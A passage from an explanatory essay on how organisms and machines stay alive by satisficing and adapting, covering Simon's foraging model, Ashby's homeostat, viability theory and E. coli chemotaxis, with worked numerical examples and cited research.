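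Simon also turned the model into a short story, "The Apple", which is reprinted in *A short story by Herbert Simon* (2020), a post on the blog Club Troppo. Its hero, Hugo, lives alone in a vast castle. Each room has four or five exits, the doors lock behind him, and he can see five or six rooms ahead through the glass. Now and then a room contains a table with a meal. Simon remarks that Hugo could have estimated how rare these rooms were if he had known more mathematics. If each room has four exits, and Hugo sees five rooms ahead and walks through about nine rooms before a table comes into view, the formula gives roughly one room with a meal in every 9,000. Even so, Hugo spends only about three hours a day looking for food.

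His troubles begin when he walks past a table of rye bread because he would prefer white. He starts to rank foods, award them points and keep a daily score. Soon he is walking 20 or 30 miles a day, losing weight and scoring worse than before. In the original maze, a forager that could see three moves ahead would raise its chance of starving from 5% to 74% if it accepted only the tenth of meals it liked best.

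A sensible maximiser would not behave like this, because it would account for the effort of searching and eat anything when close to starvation. Hugo does this once, after refusing four tables. The story shows the danger of ranking meals while ignoring the effort of finding them, but it does not refute utility theory as a whole.

A simulation offers some evidence that a forager can do well without assigning values to its options. *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?* (2016) compared strategies over 100,000 simulated winters of 500 steps each. Foragers that chose by the value they attached to each option survived just under 80% of winters. Foragers following a rule with only two internal states survived more than 85%, and their lead grew as the winters lengthened. Those using an "oracle" strategy, included as a baseline, survived about 91%. The value-based strategy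 was not a full utility maximiser, however, so its lower survival rate is only weak evidence of how an ideal maximiser would have done.

### Clumped, shrinking and contested food

Simon's formula multiplies probabilities together, which is valid only if each point's chance of holding food doesn't depend on whether other points hold food. Clumped food breaks this assumption. Suppose food still lies at 1% of points, but in blocks, so that the 27 points that come into view together either all hold food or are all bare. Food then appears on only 1% of moves, and the chance of starving within 14 moves rises from 5% to about 90%. Seeing four moves ahead lowers it only to 74%, because each move reveals three blocks rather than 81 independent points.

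Clumping also gives a cleverer forager an advantage if it can turn back, because it could search near its last meal or learn which landmarks tend to accompany food. The claim that a simple rule is nearly as good as any other therefore fails when food is clumped, although a rule such as "after eating, search nearby" is still simple and needs no utility function.

Food can also run out. If the share of points with food falls from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of starving rises from 5% to 23% for a forager that sees three moves ahead, and at 0.25% it is 48%. Lowering the aspiration level does not help, since the forager already accepts any meal and cannot live on a point without food. In Simon's maze, eating never reduces the food ahead. *The Advantage of Foraging Myopically* (2018) studies a forager that wanders over ground where food does not grow back, and which is certain to starve eventually.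 To survive indefinitely, as Simon meant it, a forager needs food that renews itself or an endless supply of new ground.

*Information Maximization Fails to Maximize Expected Utility in a Simple Foraging Model* (2010) considers a creature tracking a food source that wanders around a ring. The best search strategy depended on how variably the source moved, and the strategies that gained the most information did not always gain the most food.

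If rival foragers take half the heaps before Simon's forager arrives, it has at least a 23% chance of starving when it can see three moves ahead, the same figure as when half the food disappears. Seeing farther also helps less than the formula implies, because rivals have the most time to reach the most distant heaps.

Simple rules can still spread a group over its food in proportion to the supply. Magnuson (1995), in *Simulating probability matching in groups of foraging animals*, placed 30 simulated ducks on a pond with two food sources. Each duck went to the nearest morsel, stayed there until it had eaten, and avoided collisions. When one source released food five times as often as the other, about 25 ducks gathered near it and five near the slower one, although no duck had compared the sources. When Magnuson made the ducks compare the sources and head for the richer one, they swam back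 and forth more and passed up food right beside them. He cautioned that this second simulation may not have fairly represented the theory he was testing.

The result also required a moderate amount of food. If food was too plentiful, ducks had no reason to change sources, and if it was too scarce, those already near a source ate everything before others could get close. The simulated ducks could not starve, so the simulation supports simple rules as a way to divide a group among food sources, but does not show that every duck would get enough to eat.

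### A predator in the maze

Simon's basic forager can die only by starving. Suppose each move also carries a 1% chance that a predator kills it. If the forager can see three moves ahead, it takes about 7.2 moves to find a meal, so the predator has about a 7% chance of killing it per meal, which is higher than its risk of starving. If it can see four moves ahead, the risk of starving almost vanishes, but the risk from the predator falls only to about 6%.

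Now suppose the forager can hide safely, though it uses up food as fast in hiding as when walking. If it sees four moves ahead and hides for five moves after each meal, it goes out about half as often, but its chance of starving before each meal rises from 0.03% to 1.7%. Hiding longer protects it from the predator but brings it closer to starvation, so the best time to come out depends on how the two dangers compare.

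The interruption that Simon described in 1967 would help a forager flee from a predator it can see, but would not help it decide how hungry to become before leaving shelter when no predator is in sight. *Should I Stay or Should I Go* (2013) describes a model animal that handles this by adjusting how much it explores. It explores more when it detects features of places that have held a lot of food, even when no food is in sight, and less when it detects features of places with many predators. Changing the starting value of one setting, which stands for how likely a predator seems, reproduced differences in exploration between animals raised under different levels of predation.

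An animal like this does not need to calculate a rate of exchange between hunger and danger, but its settings imply one. Natural selection could have fixed those settings without the animal ever comparing the two. Simon's claim that the organism needs no utility function therefore still holds when there is a predator, even though the organism's needs now conflict and it can no longer meet them one by one, as it could in his simpler picture.

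### The ant on the beach

In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his 1969 book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon used another animal, an ant, to show how much the surroundings contribute to behaviour. The ant walks home across a beach shaped by wind and waves. It climbs a small, steep dune at an angle, goes round a pebble and stops to exchange information with another ant. Drawn on paper, its path is irregular and hard to describe. Someone who saw only the drawing might take it for the track of a skier on a rocky slope or a boat sailing upwind between islands.

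The ant knows roughly where its home is but cannot see far ahead, so it deals with obstacles as it meets them. Simon concluded that the complexity of the ant's path comes mostly from the beach. Another small creature with a home in the same place might take a very similar route. Simon noted that an ant is easily trapped into long detours, and he did not claim that its method was especially good.

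He treated this as a hypothesis to test. An engineer could build a machine the size of an ant, with similar senses and a few rules such as "when faced with a steep slope, try climbing it obliquely", and compare its path with the ant's. The researcher Grey Walter had built a precedent, an electromechanical "turtle" that explored a surface and returned to its nest to recharge. Miłkowski (2016) notes in *Models of Environment* that Simon had already compared his account of rationality to Grey Walter's robots in the 1956 paper.

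The ant may need more rules than Simon's sketch suggests. Callebaut cites later research showing that ants respond to a fairly large number of cues. The beach also does not explain how the ant knows where home is, and without that knowledge the path would have no direction. Miłkowski argues that what is inside the organism matters because it stays the same when the organism moves to a different environment, and so helps to explain its behaviour in all of them.

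Simon then applied the hypothesis to people. He limited it to thinking, leaving out the rest of the body, and counted a person's memories as part of the environment to which the person adapts. Counting memories this way makes the hypothesis much easier to defend, because most of what distinguishes an expert from a beginner then lies outside the "simple" thinker. Philosophers who believe that the mind extends beyond the body later adopted the ant as a classic example. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) disputed other theorists' claim that planning and inner representations of the world are irrelevant to everyday action.

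## Ashby's homeostat: adapting in order to stay within limits

Simon's forager follows one rule all its life, even if the rule stops working. The homeostat, a machine that W. Ross Ashby built in the 1940s, changes its rule whenever the rule fails. Ashby, an English psychiatrist who directed research at Barnwood House in Gloucester, described the machine in *Design for a Brain* (1952).

Ashby started from the view that the brain, like any other organ, is a means to survival. To live, an animal must keep some of its variables within certain limits. A man can cut his hair from four inches to one without harm, but will soon die if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30. Ashby called variables such as blood pressure and body temperature *essential variables*, and defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps them within their limits.

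Much of this regulation is inborn. When blood sugar falls too low, for example, the adrenal glands release adrenaline and the liver turns its stores into glucose. Learned behaviour was harder to explain. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may sniff it, stalk it or walk into it, while an experienced cat sits at a distance that keeps its skin warm. Ashby wanted to know what sort of machine could change its own behaviour in this way.

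### Four magnets and 390,625 settings

The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The magnet's angle from its central position is the variable to keep within bounds. As a magnet turns, its unit sends a current to the other three units. This current pushes their magnets, and those units send currents back. Each unit's settings determine how strongly and in which direction an incoming current pushes its magnet. Under some settings, the currents return all four magnets to the centre after a disturbance, but under others the pushes reinforce one another and the magnets swing away faster and faster.

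Ashby could make these settings by hand or leave them to a stepping switch on each unit. Each switch had 25 positions, with values he took from a published table of random numbers. When a magnet turned about 45° from the centre, a relay closed and that unit's switch stepped to its next position. The switch kept stepping every two or three seconds until the magnet came back within the limit. The four switches had 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations of positions.

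In one recorded run, Ashby connected two units. He set the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand and left the effect of unit 2 on unit 1 to a switch. At first, a push on magnet 2 moved magnet 1 the same way, magnet 1 pushed magnet 2 back, and both settled. Ashby then reversed the connection he controlled. Now magnet 1 pushed magnet 2 further in the direction of the original push, and both magnets moved away from the centre until the switch stepped to a new position. That position happened to reverse the other connection, which cancelled out Ashby's change, and the magnets returned to the centre. When he reversed his connection again, the switch had to step three times before the magnets settled.

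The switch responded only to whether its own magnet had passed the limit, and had no information about what Ashby had done. In four recoveries that Ashby described, with one or two units running, the machine needed one, four, one and three new settings, while an engineer who knew the wiring would have needed one each time.

Ashby compared the homeostat with an aircraft's automatic pilot. An ordinary automatic pilot connected backwards to the ailerons would make every roll worse until the plane crashed. A homeostat connected the same way would make the roll worse only until it passed its limit, and would then change its settings. A good setting makes the homeostat robust to small pushes, and the switches make it adaptable. But it adapts only to the conditions it meets. When Ashby tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, the machine found settings that worked with the fibre in place, but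 it became unstable when he removed the fibre.

In *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, Battle reports that simulated robots with the same architecture can stay within range of a light. The paper also explores a physical version.

### Keeping whatever works

Suppose that position 7 of a switch would bring a magnet back in one second and position 12 would take five. If the switch reaches position 12 first, it stays there and never tries position 7. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) describes the homeostat as seeking viability rather than optimality, and as a precursor to satisficing. The 45° limit works like one of Simon's aspiration levels, except that it is fixed.

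Even so, the machine can end up with a better setting than its first acceptable one. In another run, Ashby repeatedly pushed magnet 1 through the same angle. Whenever this carried magnet 2 past its limit, the switch on unit 2 stepped to a new setting. After four changes, the switch reached a setting at which the push barely moved magnet 2, and stayed there.

Random knocks have a similar effect. Suppose one knock in 10 pushes a magnet past its limit at one setting, but only one in 1,000 does at another. The first setting will last 10 knocks on average and the second 1,000. If the switch lands on each equally often, the machine will spend about 99% of its time at the second setting, without ever comparing the two.

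Ashby thought that living things adapted in much the same way. One of his examples was *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube. When the biologist Herbert Jennings released a cloud of carmine particles over it, *Stentor* first bent to one side. If the particles kept coming, it briefly reversed the current that carries water to its mouth, then contracted into its tube for about half a minute. If nothing else worked, it broke loose and swam away.

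*Stentor* resembles the homeostat only in behaviour, since Ashby had to assume that the animal contains something like the machine's switches. The animal also tries its responses in a fairly regular order. Bending disrupts it little, while contracting interrupts its feeding and leaving means building a new tube. Natural selection may therefore have partly set the order in advance.

The method has several weaknesses, most of which Ashby thought animals shared. It works only if the switches start to step before an essential variable reaches its fatal limit. He cited a girl who could not feel pain, whose mother had found her leaning unconcernedly against a hot stove. Trial and error also fails where one mistake is fatal and nothing warns of it, as with a tasteless poison. The homeostat is worse than most animals at keeping old adaptations. If it adapts to one set of conditions and then to another,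 it usually loses the first adaptation and has to start again when the old conditions return.

### How long adaptation takes

A large system could easily have enough settings to try. Thirty-five two-way switches have more than 34 billion combinations, enough to try ten new ones every second throughout a 70-year life. The problem is how long it takes to find one that works.

To estimate this, Ashby imagined a system of N parts, each with an independent chance p of becoming stable each second. If all the parts must succeed in the same second, the chance is pᴺ, so the average wait is 1/pᴺ seconds. If the parts try one after another and each keeps its success, the average waits add up to N/p. If all the parts try at the same time and each keeps its success, the average wait is on the order of 1/p. The table shows the results when p is one half.

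| How the parts succeed | Average wait, 4 parts | Average wait, 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 16 seconds | 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another | 8 seconds | 33 minutes |
| Independently | 3.5 seconds | 11 seconds |

Ashby's own figures for 1,000 parts in the last two rows were eight minutes and half a second. They do not follow from his formulas, but his conclusion does not depend on them. The important factor is whether a part can keep its success while others are still failing. Ashby compared this with a crystal, which grows because molecules can join it one at a time. It would never form if billions of molecules had to fall into place together.

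The homeostat is close to the worst case because every unit affects every other, so a step by one switch can upset a unit that had already settled. Four units can still stabilize, but Ashby concluded that a homeostat with as many parts as the human brain would have practically no chance of ever becoming stable.

A similar problem arises when one setting has to suit many environments. Suppose the machine tries ten settings a second and one in ten suits any given environment. On average, it will take one second to find a setting that suits one environment, 100 seconds for three environments, and about 3.2 billion centuries for 20.

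Complete independence also has a drawback, because what one part learns does not carry over to the others. Ashby described an experiment in which a sea anemone received pieces of meat and of filter paper soaked in meat juice on one side of its mouth. After eight or ten trials that side rejected the paper, but the other side still accepted it and had to learn separately. Some tasks also need coordination, as when a driver has to steer and change gear. Ashby therefore thought that the parts of a large adaptive system must affect one another at some times and not at others.

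### Safe states and doomed ones

The homeostat's limits enclose a set of safe states, and the machine works as long as it stays inside them. The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin later developed viability theory, a general theory of how systems stay within such limits. The *viability kernel* of a set K of safe states contains every state from which at least one course of action would keep the agent in K for ever. An agent in K but outside the kernel is still alive, but it will eventually leave K whatever it does.

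A small bird with an energy store x gives a simple example. Suppose the bird starves if x falls below 1 and cannot fly if x rises above 10, so K runs from 1 to 10. It uses 2 units of energy a day. It also chooses how hard to forage, from u = 0 (resting) to u = 1 (full effort), and a stronger bird finds more food. Its store the next day is

x + 0.5ux − 2

With a store of 4, the bird must forage at full effort to replace what it uses. With a store of 3, full effort leaves it with 2.5 the next day, then 1.75, then 0.625, and it starves. From any store between 4 and 10, it can choose an effort that keeps its store constant. The viability kernel therefore runs from 4 to 10, and a bird with a store between 1 and 4 is still alive but will starve whatever it does.

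A homeostat-like bird, which changes its behaviour only after an alarm, needs the alarm to sound while it is still well inside the kernel. Suppose each new behaviour has an even chance of working as well as full effort and otherwise finds no food, so that a failed try uses up 2 units. If the alarm sounds at 8, the bird can fail twice and still recover on its third try, so its chance of dying is one in eight. If the alarm sounds at 6, the chance is one in four. An alarm at 3 would be useless, although the bird would still be some way from starvation.

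McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, make a similar distinction between dying, which happens while the organism is still within its limits, and death, which happens at the boundary. In their models, fixed equations describe both the agent's behaviour and its surroundings, so the agent has no choice and each starting state has a single fate. With only one variable, unstable balance points separate survival from death. If the bird always forages at full effort when its store is low, the store of 4 is one of these points, because a slightly larger store will grow and a slightly smaller one will run down.

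With more variables, the fatal limit can also cut off a path that would otherwise have led to a healthy state. To find these paths, McShaffrey and Beer look for a path that just touches the limit and then recovers. They trace it backwards in time, and the traced path separates starting states that lead to survival from those that do not.

One organism's death can change another's chances of survival. When one of a pair dies, whether the other can live alone may depend on its state at that moment. Each combination of living and dead agents has its own dynamics, and there are four combinations for two agents and 1,024 for ten.

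### Survival as a utility

The rule "stay in the set" usually allows more than one action. A bird with a store of 7 can rest, forage at full effort or do anything in between, and it will still be in the kernel the next day. A bird that maximised its energy store would always forage at full effort. After two days its store would be 10.75, and it would be too heavy to fly.

A defender of utility theory can answer that this bird is maximising the wrong thing. The defender can assign a utility of 1 to any course of action that always keeps the bird within its limits, and 0 to any other. When outcomes are certain, a maximiser may then choose any course that scores 1, so the two approaches permit the same courses.

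A maximiser and an agent that settles for good enough can choose differently when survival is a matter of chance. If a course of action gives the bird a probability P of surviving, its expected utility is 1 × P + 0 × (1 − P) = P. A maximiser must prefer a 99% chance to a 95% chance, while an agent with a standard of 90% may accept either. The maximiser also needs a time limit, because over an endless future a constant daily risk of death reduces the chance of survival to zero, whether the risk is 0.1% or 1%. Over one year, the chances of survival are about 69% and 3%.

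Chance is also a problem for the viability kernel. If a fatal storm is possible on any day, no state is safe for ever and the kernel is empty. Anyone using the theory then has to require a sufficient probability of survival over some period, which means choosing numbers that the kernel had seemed to make unnecessary. The homeostat works without these numbers, but an observer needs them to judge how well it works.

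Another way to turn survival into optimisation is the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how living things persist. *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers* (Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy, 2020) explains that an organism spends most of its life in a fairly small set of states. In the theory, the *surprise* of a sensory state is the negative logarithm of its probability for that kind of organism, so being on dry land is highly surprising for a fish. An organism that keeps surprise low tends to stay within its limits. It cannot calculate surprise directly, because that would require exhaustive knowledge of what causes its sensations, so in the theory it minimises a substitute called free energy. Corcoran and colleagues caution that a system may fit this description without carrying out any such computation.

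### Information that survival depends on

An organism's internal state can match many features of its surroundings that don't affect whether it survives. In 2018, Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert proposed a way to separate the useful information from the rest. They compare the organism with an imaginary version in which the match between its internal state and its surroundings is scrambled, but everything else about both is the same at the start. The value of the information is the difference in how well the two versions survive.

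Suppose food is equally likely to be in either of two places and a bird always remembers which. It has a 98% chance of surviving if it goes to the right place and a 50% chance if it goes to the wrong one. Scrambling its memory makes it right only half the time, which lowers its chance of survival to 74%. The memory therefore adds 24 percentage points to its chance of survival. If the bird also remembers the colour of a nearby leaf, and scrambling that memory changes nothing, it holds two bits of information but only one matters to its survival.

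Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure survival more abstractly, using entropy to measure how far a system avoids spreading out over many possible states. A stone scores well, but it would score just as well if its information about its surroundings were scrambled, so that information has no value to it. The physical reason, according to Vakarelov's *The cognitive agent*, is that strong chemical bonds hold a rock together whatever it does, whereas a cell has to keep rebuilding itself from matter and energy it takes in. For Vakarelov, the function of cognition is to make up for an agent's limited information so that it can choose better actions.

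The value measured by scrambling depends on the period chosen. Knowing where to find water may not affect whether an animal survives the next hour, but may determine whether it survives the week. The value can also be negative, as when a bird's accurate memory of a feeding place leads it to a waiting hawk.

### Whether a regulator needs a model

The homeostat keeps its magnets within bounds without anything that looks like a map of its surroundings. Yet Conant and Ashby (1970) proved in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have a structure that corresponds to the system it regulates, which seems to require such a map. They applied the result to the brain.

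The theorem covers only the simplest of the best regulators, not those that are merely good enough. It also assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state and fixed responses to that state, as *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) points out, and real organisms have neither.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a result that applies much more widely. Whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. This holds whether the agent is regulating its surroundings or its own internal state. In the homeostat, an observer might treat a switch's position as a belief about which way the outside connection runs, and a step of the switch as an update to that belief. The theorem guarantees that some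 such interpretation exists, but it does not show that the agent contains a separate model that it consults.

*The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (Page, 2026) proposes that any adaptive system must perform six computations to persist. It must adjust how much energy it commits, select which inputs matter, judge what is good or bad for it, locate itself and other things, distinguish itself from its surroundings, and change its own settings with experience. Escape from danger is not on the list because it combines several of these. Page offers the theory as a working hypothesis and leaves open whether the list is complete.

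The homeostat changes its own settings, and its limits provide a crude judgement of good and bad. It cannot locate anything or tell itself apart from its surroundings. This does not refute Page, because the homeostat, like a thermostat, does not have to keep itself in existence.

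## Bacteria climbing a chemical gradient

Ashby could only assume that animals contain something like the homeostat's switches, but biologists have identified the proteins that control how the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards nutrients, a behaviour called chemotaxis. *E. coli* is about two micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long, and the nutrients it swims towards include the amino acids aspartate and serine.

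Each straight swim, or run, lasts about a second. The cell then tumbles briefly and sets off in a new, largely random direction. It cannot steer towards food and can only change how soon it tumbles. When the concentration of an attractant has been rising, the cell tumbles later, so runs that happen to go towards it last longer. Suppose a cell swims back and forth along a line at 20 micrometres a second. If runs towards the food last 1.1 seconds on average and runs away from it last 0.9 seconds, the cell gets 4 micrometres closer to the food every two seconds, which is a tenth of its swimming speed.

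Unlike Simon's forager, which could see food several moves ahead, *E. coli* finds out whether a direction is good only by swimming in it. Its standard is whether conditions are better than they were a moment ago, so in Simon's terms its aspiration level changes with experience.

### From receptor to flagella

The cell's receptors sit in clusters in its membrane, together with an enzyme, CheA. Active CheA attaches phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY, which then binds to the motors that turn the flagella and makes the cell tumble. When an attractant binds to a receptor, CheA becomes less active, and within a fraction of a second the cell tumbles less.

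Without a slower process that resets its tumbling rate, a cell in a uniformly rich place would keep making long runs in every direction. The enzyme CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA more active, and the enzyme CheB removes them. When an attractant lowers CheA's activity, CheB removes fewer methyl groups while CheR keeps adding them. The methyl groups build up until CheA is as active as before and the cell tumbles at its usual rate again. Resetting takes around ten seconds after a small change in concentration and can take ten minutes after a very large one.

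The methyl groups are the cell's memory because they reflect the concentration over the last few seconds. The bound attractant reflects the current concentration, so CheA's activity depends on the difference between the two. Biologists call the resetting "adaptation", although the cell follows the same rule throughout.

### Berg and Purcell's limit

Attractant molecules reach the cell at random, so even a perfect sensor would make errors. In 1977 Berg and Purcell, in *Physics of Chemoreception*, calculated the smallest possible error in measuring a concentration c. As a fraction of c, it is roughly

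Δc/c ≈ 1/√(DacT)

Here D measures how fast the molecules diffuse, a is the cell's radius and T is the time spent measuring. At a concentration of one micromolar, a cell with a radius of one micrometre could measure the concentration to within 1% in about a hundredth of a second. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of T, so getting within 0.1% would take about a second.

The cell has roughly a second to gather information about its direction, because that information is of little use once it tumbles. Even if it never tumbled, random collisions with water molecules would turn it off course within a few seconds.

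Berg and Purcell applied their theory to an experiment in which the concentration of serine rose by about 7% per millimetre. For a cell swimming at 15 micrometres a second, the concentration would rise by only 0.1% each second. They calculated that an ideal cell would need at least 0.27 seconds to detect this by comparing earlier and later concentrations, which would leave it time to act.

Comparing the concentration at its front and back would be harder for a bacterium than comparing over time, because the difference across the cell is only about 0.01%. The comparison would take about 1.7 seconds, and the cell's movement would spoil it, because a swimming cell runs into more molecules at its front than at its back even where the concentration is uniform. For a cell that absorbed every molecule it touched, this would create a false gradient 600 times steeper than the real one. *E. coli* absorbs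 only a few percent of them, so the problem is smaller, though Berg and Purcell still thought it severe. Comparing over time largely avoids this problem, because swimming at a steady speed affects the earlier and later measurements in the same way.

They also found that a cell needs few receptors. About 3,100, covering less than a thousandth of its surface, would capture half as many molecules as a completely covered cell, and ten times as many would capture about 91%. A molecule that bumps into the cell will probably hit it many more times before drifting away, so it has many chances to hit a receptor. Because the receptors for one chemical take up so little of the surface, the cell has room for receptors for others.

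Berg and Purcell showed that a perfect sensor could detect the gradients that bacteria respond to in time to use them. They concluded that the chemotaxis machinery appeared to be "nearly optimum", and others took up the idea. Bialek and Setayeshgar, in *Physical limits to biochemical signaling*, credited them with showing that the noise of counting molecules directly limits chemotaxis. But the calculation did not show that a bacterium's sensor is nearly perfect, and one of its implications turned out to be wrong. A cell that depended on counting every molecule should spread its receptors widely, but *E. coli* packs them into dense clusters, mostly at its ends.

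### A hundredth of a bit per second

To find out how much a cell actually learns, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured information in bits per second. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers, such as whether the concentration is rising or falling. They first derived the fastest speed at which a cell could climb a shallow gradient with a given amount of information:

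v/v₀ ≤ F √(ln 2 × I / 12Dᵣ)

Here v is the speed up the gradient, v₀ is the swimming speed and I is the information rate. Dᵣ measures how quickly the cell turns off course during a run. F depends on how the cell runs and tumbles, and is about 0.53 for a typical *E. coli*. Because of the square root, a cell needs four times the information rate to double its maximum speed up the gradient.

A swimming cell's movements change the concentration it encounters, so its behaviour and its surroundings would be correlated even if it ignored the attractant. Mattingly and colleagues therefore measured the signal, the response and the noise separately. They tracked free cells to find what changes in concentration a swimming cell encounters. To measure the response, they held cells still, raised and lowered the concentration of a chemical similar to aspartate by 10%, and followed CheA's activity with fluorescent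 labels in 442 cells. To measure the noise, they recorded 262 cells at a constant concentration. They also tracked cells swimming in real gradients. The table applies the relationships they found to three gradients.

| Rise in concentration per millimetre | Information rate | Time to gather one bit | Speed up the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.002 bits/s | 7.6 minutes | 0.4 μm/s |
| 20% | 0.009 bits/s | 1.9 minutes | 0.9 μm/s |
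| 40% | 0.035 bits/s | 28 seconds | 1.7 μm/s |

A cell would need about one bit of information per second to determine whether it was heading the right way before every tumble. *E. coli* often has about a hundredth of that, so many of its decisions are little better than guesses. It still climbs the gradient because a slight bias adds up over many runs. With 0.01 bits per second, a cell that runs and tumbles in this way can climb at no more than about 6% of its swimming speed, and *E. coli* climbs at about 4%. Across the gradients tested, it reached about 66% of the best speed possible with the information it had.

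### Far below the physical limit

The 66% figure does not show whether the cell could have gathered more information. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2024) compares the information in CheA's activity with the information in the arrival of molecules at the cell's surface, which is all that a perfect sensor could use. *Nature Physics* published it in 2026 as *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals*.

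In experiments with aspartate at 0.1, 1 and 10 micromolar, *E. coli* captured at most about 1.4% of the available information in very shallow gradients. The share was highest near 1 micromolar, because fewer receptors were bound at lower concentrations and the receptors responded less to each extra molecule at higher ones. In a gradient of 40% per millimetre, the share rose to about 10%, because even a poor sensor can detect a strong signal, so a perfect sensor has less of an advantage.

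Most of the information is lost inside the cell. CheA's activity drifts up and down over about ten seconds even when the concentration is constant, and this drift is much larger than the noise from molecules arriving at random. CheA's activity therefore contains little of the information available from the molecules outside, though *E. coli* uses what it does contain efficiently.

A better sensor could make the cell much faster. By the square-root rule, ten times the information would allow about three times the speed. Endres (2026) reports in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* that a simulated ideal cell climbed a few times faster than one with the measured pathway. A longer version of *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* suggests that such a cell could in principle evolve or be engineered.

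Why natural selection has not produced one is unclear. Mattingly and colleagues suggest several possible reasons:

- The sensor has to work over a wide range of concentrations, which weakens its response at high ones.
- Its clusters contain receptors for several kinds of food, so each has less effect.
- Groups of bacteria eat the attractant and so create the gradient they climb. Such gradients can be steeper than 100% per millimetre, and a crude sensor may then be enough.
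- Better sensing may cost more energy and protein than it is worth.

They propose measuring single cells and mutants. If some came much closer to the limit, the resources needed for better sensing or the demands of other tasks would be a likelier explanation for the shortfall than an unavoidable constraint. Endres notes that cells differ in how much information they transmit, but even the best remain well below the limit.

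Other work supports the idea that limited resources constrain sensing. NWO (2015), the Dutch research council, described a theory in which a cell's precision depends on the time, energy and proteins it devotes to sensing. The scarcest of the three sets the limit, so adding more of the others doesn't help, and the best design makes all three equally limiting. The researchers found that *E. coli* follows this principle. A cell could therefore divide its resources well and still fall far short of what physics allows. *Bacterial sensors poised at criticality* (2026) reports that the receptor clusters switch spontaneously between active and inactive states, and that cells balance strong amplification against a fast response. That amplification may make some of the noise unavoidable.

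It is also unclear how much a cell would gain from more information. Endres cites a model, fitted to experiments, in which climbing speed varied by only a few percent across a wide range of noise levels. That is hard to reconcile with an ideal cell that climbs several times faster, and Endres thinks biochemically detailed simulations are essential to test this. Noise may even help in patchy surroundings, where an occasional very long run carries a cell to a new area.

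The marine bacterium *Vibrio ordalii* seems to be about 90 times farther from the physical limit than originally estimated. The original estimate put it within a factor of about six of the limit, but treated every tenth of a second as a separate measurement. Mattingly and colleagues point out that the cell could average over 0.45 seconds, and that the possible precision grows with the cube of the averaging time, which accounts for the factor of 90.

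### Exact resetting with inexact parts

A cell contains only a few hundred molecules of CheR, and the number varies by chance between cells. Earlier models could explain exact resetting only if the reaction rates were precisely matched, which made it hard to explain how cells with different amounts of CheR all reset exactly. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism that does not need this matching.

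In its simplest form, CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate, V_R, while CheB removes them only from active receptors. If A is the activity of the receptors, the number of methylated receptors changes at the rate

V_R − V_B × A / (K + A)

V_B is CheB's maximum rate, and K is the activity at which it works at half that rate. If V_R is 1, V_B is 3 and K is 10, addition and removal balance when A is 5. If attractant lowers A to 2, CheB removes methyl groups at a rate of only 0.5 while CheR still adds them at a rate of 1, so methylation builds up until A returns to 5. The concentration of attractant does not appear in the expression, so the two rates balance at the same activity in rich and poor surroundings.

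If the cell makes twice as much CheR, V_R becomes 2 and the balance moves to 20. The cell tumbles more often everywhere, but it still resets exactly to its new level. If V_R reached 3, however, CheB could never remove methyl groups as fast as CheR adds them.

Barkai and Leibler tested a fuller model by randomly changing every reaction rate and protein concentration by a factor of two. More than 80% of the altered systems still reset to within about 15% of their original activity. Changing most rates one at a time, even by several orders of magnitude, had little effect. The time taken to reset varied widely.

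Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) then tested the prediction in living bacteria by systematically varying the amounts of the pathway's proteins. The cells' reset time and steady behaviour varied strongly, but the precision of resetting did not. Because the experiment changed the amounts directly, this is good evidence that precision comes from how the proteins connect.

Engineers call this arrangement integral feedback, which a car's cruise control can illustrate. If the control adds throttle in proportion to how far the car is below the chosen speed, the car must stay a little slow on a hill to keep the extra throttle. If the control instead keeps adding throttle for as long as the car is slow, the car returns to the chosen speed on any hill the engine can manage. In *E. coli*, the number of methyl groups corresponds to the throttle, and it keeps rising or falling until the activity is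 back at its balance.

*Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* (Andrews, Yi and Iglesias, 2006) showed that the same feedback also lets the cell estimate how fast the concentration is changing while filtering out rapid noise. The feedback is robust because these properties depend on the methylation process and not on the rest of the pathway.

The homeostat tried settings at random until one worked, while this feedback always pushes the activity in the right direction. But the feedback can only restore a balance, so if swimming up a gradient led a cell into danger it could not sense, the feedback would not change the rule the cell follows.

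### What resetting costs

Bacteria can climb a steady gradient faster if they do not reset exactly. *E. coli* resets exactly after a change in aspartate but not after a change in serine. *The Role of Adaptation in Bacterial Speed Races* (Wong-Ng, Melbinger and colleagues, 2016) found that the average run stayed the same length over more than a thousandfold range of aspartate concentrations, but roughly doubled from low to high serine concentrations.

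The researchers then raced bacteria from the same population up narrow channels, some with a gradient of aspartate and others with an equal gradient of serine. The leading bacteria advanced faster in serine, although they swam at about the same speed in both. To test whether serine was simply a stronger signal, the researchers also added a constant background of serine to the aspartate channel. The background gave the cells no direction to follow, but it stopped them from resetting exactly, and they climbed the aspartate gradient faster. Longer runs are one likely reason, because they take a cell through a larger change in concentration.

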